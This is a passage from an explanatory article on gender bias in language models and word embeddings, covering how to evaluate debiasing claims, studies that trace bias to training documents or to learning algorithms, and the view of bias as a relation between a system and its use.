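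The experiment shows that users can pass on a strong bias, but the researchers created that bias with their instructions, so ordinary assistants may not have this effect. They also tested only one model, at one university, with about 20 essays for each combination of condition and gender. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a neutral assistant may reduce students' existing stereotypes, but the fall in stereotypical jobs from 45% to 39% could easily be chance.

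The result also shows a weakness of intrinsic scores. The two assistants had identical parameters, so an intrinsic test of Llama 3.3 without the hidden instructions would give both the same score. But the agency gap in the plans they wrote by themselves was 0.019 for one and 0.343 for the other.

Making an assistant less biased may not be enough to change what people write with it. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Baumler and Daumé in which people wrote stories with predictive text. The stories remained stereotypical even when the suggested words went against the stereotype.

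### What a convincing evaluation would include

A company that claims to have removed gender bias from a career-advice assistant should first say which harm it means and which standard of fairness it used. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, students with the neutral assistant recommended male-dominated jobs for 62% of the men and 60% of the women. This treats men and women nearly equally, but the recommendations would still be skewed under a standard of parity between male- and female-dominated jobs.

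The company should then test the complete product, including its hidden instructions, on realistic requests that it didn't use to develop the debiasing method. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) comes closer to such a test by comparing eight debiasing methods on the responses of seven models. If the model is trained further, the company should test it again, because retraining can bring back a gap, as it did in the LEACE experiment on biographies.

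One measure of behaviour isn't enough either. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) used nine demographic variations of job applications to test a program that ranks applicants. In all nine, enough of the original top ten candidates stayed in the top ten to pass an 80% threshold, but measures of the ranking's stability and quality showed differences. One quality measure triggered a warning even for the unaltered applications, which suggests a poor ranking program rather than bias.

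To rule out the possibility that the bias score fell only because debiasing damaged the model, the company could compare the debiased model with one changed by a similar amount for an unrelated purpose. Trhlik and colleagues did this by adding random duplicates, instead of gender-swapped sentences, to the training text. The company should also check for other kinds of bias, and report accuracy separately for requests that mention women, men or occupations.

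The test must be large enough to detect the difference that matters. If an employer interviews about half its applicants, estimating the gap between women's and men's interview rates to within 2 percentage points takes about 4,800 applications from each group. Sending the same résumés under women's and men's names usually takes fewer applications. For a writing assistant, the company also needs a trial that compares what people write using the old version, the new version and no assistant.

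## Whether the bias lies in the data or in the model

A good test can show that a career-advice assistant steers women away from engineering, but not what its developer should change. One view is that a model reproduces the bias in its training text, so the developer needs better text. Another is that training adds bias of its own, so the developer should train the model differently. Some researchers think the examples used to fine-tune a model for its task matter most. Others think bias is a relation between a system and its use in society, and that neither the data nor the model contains it.

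### Tracing bias to documents

Few researchers believe without qualification that a model only mirrors its text. Some of the best evidence for that view comes from Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, who traced the bias in GloVe word vectors to particular documents. They defined the differential bias of a document p as

Δₚ = B(w) − B(w̃)

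Here B is a bias score, w is the set of vectors trained on the whole collection, and w̃ is the set trained without p. A document with a positive value raises the bias, and one with a negative value lowers it.

Calculating this directly would mean retraining the vectors once for every document, or 1.4 million times for the researchers' collection of New York Times articles. They estimated it instead. Removing a document subtracts its word counts from the totals that GloVe learns from. Each word's vector then moves approximately to

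new w ≈ w − H⁻¹ × (gradient with new counts − gradient with old counts)

Training has already minimised the word's loss under the old counts, so the gradient at the old vector is zero. Under the new counts the gradient is no longer zero, and H, which measures how sharply the loss curves, determines how far away the new minimum is. To keep the calculation fast, Brunet and colleagues treated GloVe's other parameters as fixed and updated only the vectors for words in the bias test.

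The researchers measured bias with a Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close science words and arts words are to words for men and women. The effect size was 0.96 for Simple English Wikipedia and 1.14 for the New York Times. When the researchers removed sets of documents and retrained the vectors, the changes in effect size followed their estimates very closely (r² of at least 0.985).

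A few documents had a large effect. Removing ten of the 29,344 Wikipedia articles cut the score by 40%, compared with 4% for ten articles picked by a simpler counting method. Removing 1,000 New York Times articles, or 0.07% of the collection, reversed the association. Removing 10,000 also cut the score of word2vec vectors from 1.35 to 0.11, although the researchers had chosen the articles for their effect on GloVe.

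Many of the influential articles changed the bias score in the direction one would expect. Obituaries of male astronomers raised it, and a report on the obstacles facing women in astronomy lowered it. But the article that lowered it most was about a study of hormone therapy, where women probably appear as patients. The score can therefore fall without any change in how the newspaper portrays female scientists.

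The WEAT score averages over a few words, some of them rare, such as "astronomy" and "hers", and the vectors of rare words change easily. Brunet and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this to manipulate the WEAT. Deleting those 1,000 articles, 0.07% of the total, would change the score far more than it would change the newspaper's general portrayal of women, so the result doesn't mean that those articles contained all the stereotypes.

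Because the experiment also kept the learning algorithm fixed, it shows that the text affects the bias but can't rule out that the algorithm adds to it. Even on identical Wikipedia text, training runs with different random starting points gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.15.

### From a collection of text to a language model

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How far can bias go?*, compared a language model with its training text. They studied OLMo 7B, an early OLMo model whose developers published its three-trillion-token training collection, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, the researchers sampled 100,000 documents and looked for sentences that mentioned the occupation and a gendered word such as "she" or "husband". They ignored texts that contained words for both genders.

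Only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned female, and "homemaker" was the most female at 84.8%. For most occupations, women were rarer in Dolma than in American labour statistics.

The researchers then had the base model complete openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber". They gave equivalent instructions to two later versions, one trained on example answers and the other trained further on preferences. They also measured how far each occupation was from an even split between women and men:

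| Text | Women's share compared with Dolma | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | | 25 points |
| Base model | 8.5 points lower | 35 points |
| After example answers | 10.5 points higher | 21 points |
| After preferences | 27.1 points higher | 25 points |

The base model's gender split by occupation followed Dolma's closely, but with fewer women. The final version made women the majority in most occupations. On average, its split was as far from even as Dolma's, but mostly in the opposite direction. Part of the old pattern remained, since women's share rose by 52 percentage points in the life and social sciences but by only 10 in construction and 7 in repair work.

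Thaler and colleagues conclude that the base model amplified the under-representation of women in Dolma. Some of this apparent amplification may come from the way gender was counted. A sentence such as "The nurse asked him to sit down" counts as evidence of a male nurse, so references to patients and customers distort the figures for Dolma. The text generated from the prompts is mainly about the worker and mentions fewer other people. A model that described workers exactly as Dolma does could therefore still appear more skewed.

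The preprint's abstract reported that instruction tuning partly corrected the under-representation of women but left stereotypical associations in place. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2026), omits this finding, although "alignment" remains in the subtitle. It focuses on amplification and adds that amplification occurs regardless of prompt type or sampling settings. The preprint supports this with a regression in which those two factors explained only about 2% of the variation in the base model's gender proportions.

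Both versions recommend dealing with bias in the data. That would address the base model's close resemblance to Dolma, but post-training moved women's share much further from Dolma's than pretraining did. A developer who balanced the pretraining text would still have to check the effect of post-training.

### Two base models that lean in opposite directions

OLMo 7B's base model wrote fewer women than labour statistics would predict in most occupations. Gadhia and colleagues found that the newer OLMo 3 base model wrote more women than the statistics would predict in nearly all of 84 occupations. The two studies differ in too many ways to show why their results differ, but their methods suggest some possible reasons.

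The prompts may be part of the explanation. Thaler and colleagues used short openings that didn't mention gender, such as "The plumber works", which could begin almost any kind of text. The OLMo 3 prompt introduced a personal narrative that would "fill in any missing details (for example: name, gender, ethnicity)". A model given this prompt may continue as if it were completing a writing exercise about diversity.

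The studies also counted differently. Thaler and colleagues would discard a story about a carpenter and "her husband" because it contains words for both genders, and a story about a carpenter called Maria if it used no word on their list. The classifier in the OLMo 3 study could label both carpenters as women. If stories about women mention husbands and sons more often than stories about men mention wives and daughters, which neither study tested, the word list would undercount women.

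The pretraining text is another possible cause. Kyle O'Brien noted that much of the text from late in OLMo 3's pretraining resembles the examples developers use to train assistants. If other assistants wrote some of it, the base model could have learned their tendency to write about women. Gadhia and colleagues examined OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples but not its pretraining text, so their study can't show whether the base model mirrors that text.

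Running both base models on both sets of prompts, and counting the results with both methods, would show how much the prompts and counting methods affect the results. Any remaining difference would have to come from the models or their training text.

### When editing vectors equals editing text

Asking whether bias lies in the data or the model assumes that the two can be separated. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that for some word vectors, subtracting gender after training gives the same result as training on different text.

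Their proof uses the fact that GloVe and the common version of word2vec both compress a large table, M. The table has a row for each word and a column for each neighbouring word. The entry M(w, x) records how strongly w and x occur together. In word2vec, for example, it is the logarithm of how much more often they do so than chance would predict, minus a constant. The algorithm gives each word a word vector and a context vector, and tries to reproduce every entry by multiplying them:

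M(w, x) = w · x′

Here w is the word vector of one word and x′ is the context vector of the other. This is called matrix factorisation.

Now choose some pairs of gendered words, such as "man" and "woman". By the paper's definition, text is unbiased with respect to these pairs if M(w, x) = M(w, y) for every pair (x, y) and every word w outside the pairs. "Nurse" must be as strongly linked to "man" as to "woman". The proof then has three steps:

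1. The difference between the two entries is w · (x′ − y′), so w is unbiased exactly when this is zero.
2. If the vectors reproduce the table perfectly, and context vectors have the same geometry as word vectors, then every context vector is the same multiple λ of its word vector. The difference is therefore λ w · (x − y).
3. Projection removes from w everything that lies along x − y, for every chosen pair. The difference is now zero, so the edited vectors reproduce an unbiased table.

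Suppose the vectors have three numbers each and λ is 1. Let "man" be (2, 1, 0), "woman" (2, −1, 0), "policeman" (1, 1, 0.5), "policewoman" (1, −1, −0.5) and "nurse" (1, −0.5, −0.4). The difference between "man" and "woman" is (0, 2, 0), so projection sets the second number of "nurse" to zero:

| Link between "nurse" and | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| man | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| woman | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| policeman | 0.3 | 0.8 |
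| policewoman | 1.7 | 1.2 |

"Nurse" is now equally linked to "man" and "woman". But it is still more closely linked to "policewoman" than to "policeman", because those two words also differ in the third number. The theorem guarantees balance only for the pairs that the developer chose.

Hard debiasing doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. It rescales every vector to length 1, so they no longer reproduce the table. It also removes only the main direction that the pairs share, but the theorem requires removing every direction in which any chosen pair differs. And word vectors with a few hundred numbers each can't perfectly reproduce a table with many thousands of columns. The proof doesn't cover transformers such as BERT.

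Where the theorem's conditions do hold, someone who examined the finished vectors couldn't tell whether the developer had edited them or the text. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the bias came from, because a developer can edit the model to correct bias it learned from its text.

The theorem doesn't guarantee the removal of every trace of gender, even if the developer lists every pair of gendered words. The definition of unbiased text covers only the columns for those words. It doesn't constrain the entry for "nurse" and "receptionist", so a text can satisfy it and still mention the two jobs in similar contexts. Gonen and Goldberg found that such words still group together in debiased vectors.

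The definition also treats "queen" as biased, so someone still has to choose which words to leave alone, and that choice greatly affects the results. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that with Bolukbasi and colleagues' list of exceptions, projection kept only 16.5% of strong analogies based on definitional gender but 80.0% of strong stereotypical ones. They then tried editing a word only if it lies more along a direction built from stereotypical pairs, such as "doctor" and "midwife", than along one built from definitional pairs. With this rule, the same projection kept 94.9% of the definitional analogies and 36.7% of the stereotypical ones.

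### What learning adds

Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, rejects the idea that a model merely reflects its dataset. Some design choices cause less harm than others, and changing the design can be easier than collecting comprehensive data. Developers also can't anticipate every feature of messy, real data that will cause bias. *Bias in the Machine?* describes Hooker's two conditions for repairing data. Developers must know in advance which attributes lead to harm, and they need complete and reliable labels for them. Even then, a model may use other features as substitutes for those attributes. These conditions are hard to meet for gendered text, since a word such as "combat" in a recommendation letter can be a clue to the applicant's gender.

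Hooker gives training length and differential privacy as examples of design choices that can affect accuracy for under-represented groups. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can influence a model. If only 100 of 1,000 sentences about nurses are about men, a model that can learn only a little from each sentence may learn less about male nurses than about female ones. The text is the same with or without differential privacy, so the additional error comes from the training method.

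The way a model chooses its words can also add skew. Suppose it gives "she" a probability of 70% and "he" 30% after a sentence about a nurse. If it picks words in proportion to their probabilities, 70% of its nurses will be women. At a temperature of 0.7, a common setting that favours likely words, the figure rises to 77%. If the model always picks the likeliest word, every nurse will be a woman. As expected, higher temperatures reduced the odds that OLMo 3 wrote about a woman, but the sampling settings made little difference in OLMo 7B.

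Ethayarajh and colleagues measured how much word2vec adds to the associations in its text. They trained vectors on Wikipedia and calculated each word's component along the difference between words for men and words for women. They then calculated what that component would have been if the vectors had reproduced the text's counts perfectly. Negative numbers mean closer to women:

| Words | Expected from the counts | In the vectors |
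|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| 68 stereotyped words, average size | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 164 words gendered by definition, average size | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 200 neutral words, average size | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Word2vec amplified the gender of stereotyped words and of words gendered by definition, but not of neutral words. The researchers had to estimate the constants used to calculate the expected values, but a wrong estimate would scale those values by similar proportions for all words, so it wouldn't easily explain why only some groups changed.

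Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to shared neighbours. These bring "doctor" and "surgeon" together, even if the two words seldom appear in the same sentence, and also pull "nurse" towards words for women. The gender association of "architect" even reversed, from slightly female in the counts to slightly male in the vectors.

Someone who thinks models mirror their text could rightly reply that shared neighbours are in the text too, but an algorithm that used only direct counts would have learned much less of the stereotype. The amount of bias that learning "adds" therefore depends on which patterns in the text we take as the starting point. Brunet and colleagues changed the text and kept the algorithm fixed, but a developer could do the reverse. Either change can have a large effect, so it makes little sense to assign one percentage of the bias to the text and another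 to the algorithm.

If learning adds bias, developers can change a model's architecture, loss function or training method without collecting new data. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* argues that such changes are often necessary because a perfectly balanced dataset may be unobtainable. It also points out that many formal definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, so people still have to decide which one to build into the loss.

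### Data for the task

Many companies take a pretrained model and train it further for one task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether the pretrained model's bias carries over to the new task. They first measured bias in RoBERTa by comparing the probabilities of "he" and "she" in sentences such as "She is a nurse". They then trained it to predict people's occupations from the Bias in Bios biographies, with the pronouns removed. For each occupation, they compared how often the model predicted it correctly for women and for men.

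The researchers altered RoBERTa before training it for the task. In one experiment they used SentenceDebias at up to 50 times its normal strength. In another they skipped pretraining and started from random numbers. They also tried leaving RoBERTa alone and balancing the biographies, by removing some from the more common gender in each occupation. The table shows how closely the gender gaps across occupations matched those of the ordinary system:

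| Change | Correlation with the original gaps |
|---|---|
| SentenceDebias at 50 times normal strength | 0.96 |
| No pretraining | 0.93 |
| Balanced biographies | 0.94 |

Correlations compare the pattern of the gaps and might not reveal a change in their size. But with SentenceDebias at any strength, the program remained about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. Skipping pretraining reduced overall accuracy from 86.3% to 80.4% but did not remove the disparities.

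In a regression, the biographies appeared to matter more than the pretrained model. A 10% increase in the prevalence of women's biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates. A reduction in RoBERTa's bias as large as the one debiasing achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

Yet balancing the biographies barely helped. Steed and colleagues explain that the number of women is only a proxy for bias in the data. Balancing it leaves other differences between women's and men's biographies in place, just as balancing Wang and colleagues' photographs left other differences between the women and men in them.

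The same paper's second task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, suggests another explanation. RoBERTa, when trained for this task, tended to flag harmless comments that contained words such as "gay". Deleting every mention of such words from the training comments left the pattern of bias almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.93). When Steed and colleagues also skipped pretraining, the correlation fell to 0.09. But a model without pretraining could learn the bias from even a few mentions of these words in the comments.

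Either source was therefore enough to produce the bias, so removing only one left the bias in place. The same could be true of pretraining text and biographies, since both link surgeons with men. If so, an experiment that removes one source and finds no change doesn't prove that the source is harmless. However, the toxicity task covered many kinds of identity terms, so it doesn't establish that the same happens with gender and occupations.

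Steed and colleagues recommend that developers focus on the quality of the task data and test for harm where people will use the system. This advice suits a company that trains a classifier on hundreds of thousands of examples. It is less useful to someone who only writes prompts for a chat model and has no task data to improve. For that user, the nearest equivalent is the developer's post-training data. Counting the gendered words in those data may not be enough, since the counts in OLMo 3's example answers don't explain why it began to write about more women.

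### Bias as a relation

Other critics think it is a mistake to ask where bias lies. Tech Policy Press' *Getting beyond minimizing harms of algorithmic systems* cites Amazon's recruitment program, which the company scrapped after it showed bias against women. The problem could have been the training data, an employee's choice of algorithm, the marginalisation of women in the technology industry, or the belief that an algorithm can judge merit fairly. The article concludes that "we aren't 'locating' problems, we're creating them", because how people describe a failure determines what they try to fix.

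On this view, a model is biased only in relation to how people use it. Suppose a model strongly associates mechanics with men. The association helps it answer a question about the American workforce, but could harm a woman if the model ranks her application for a mechanic's job. The model and its training text are the same in both cases. This view fits Blodgett and colleagues' demand that researchers say who is harmed and how.

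Studying data and models is still useful even if the bias lies in neither alone, because changing one of them can help. Once an employer has specified a use and a standard of fairness, researchers can test whether changing the text, the training or the task data would help most.

The relational view adds remedies that the others leave out. An employer can change who makes the final decision, let applicants appeal, or decide not to rank people by computer. Partnership on AI's *Fairer algorithmic decision making and its consequences* reports the criticism that debiasing addresses only some kinds of bias and can distract from more serious harms. A screening program that treats women and men identically may still reject both for bad reasons and without explanation.

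An employer can end the harm from a model's biased ranking of job applicants by no longer using the model to rank them, without changing its training data or parameters. The developer of a general assistant has less control over how its model is used, because users decide what to ask. It can forbid some uses, but to reduce bias in the rest it has to work on the data and the model.
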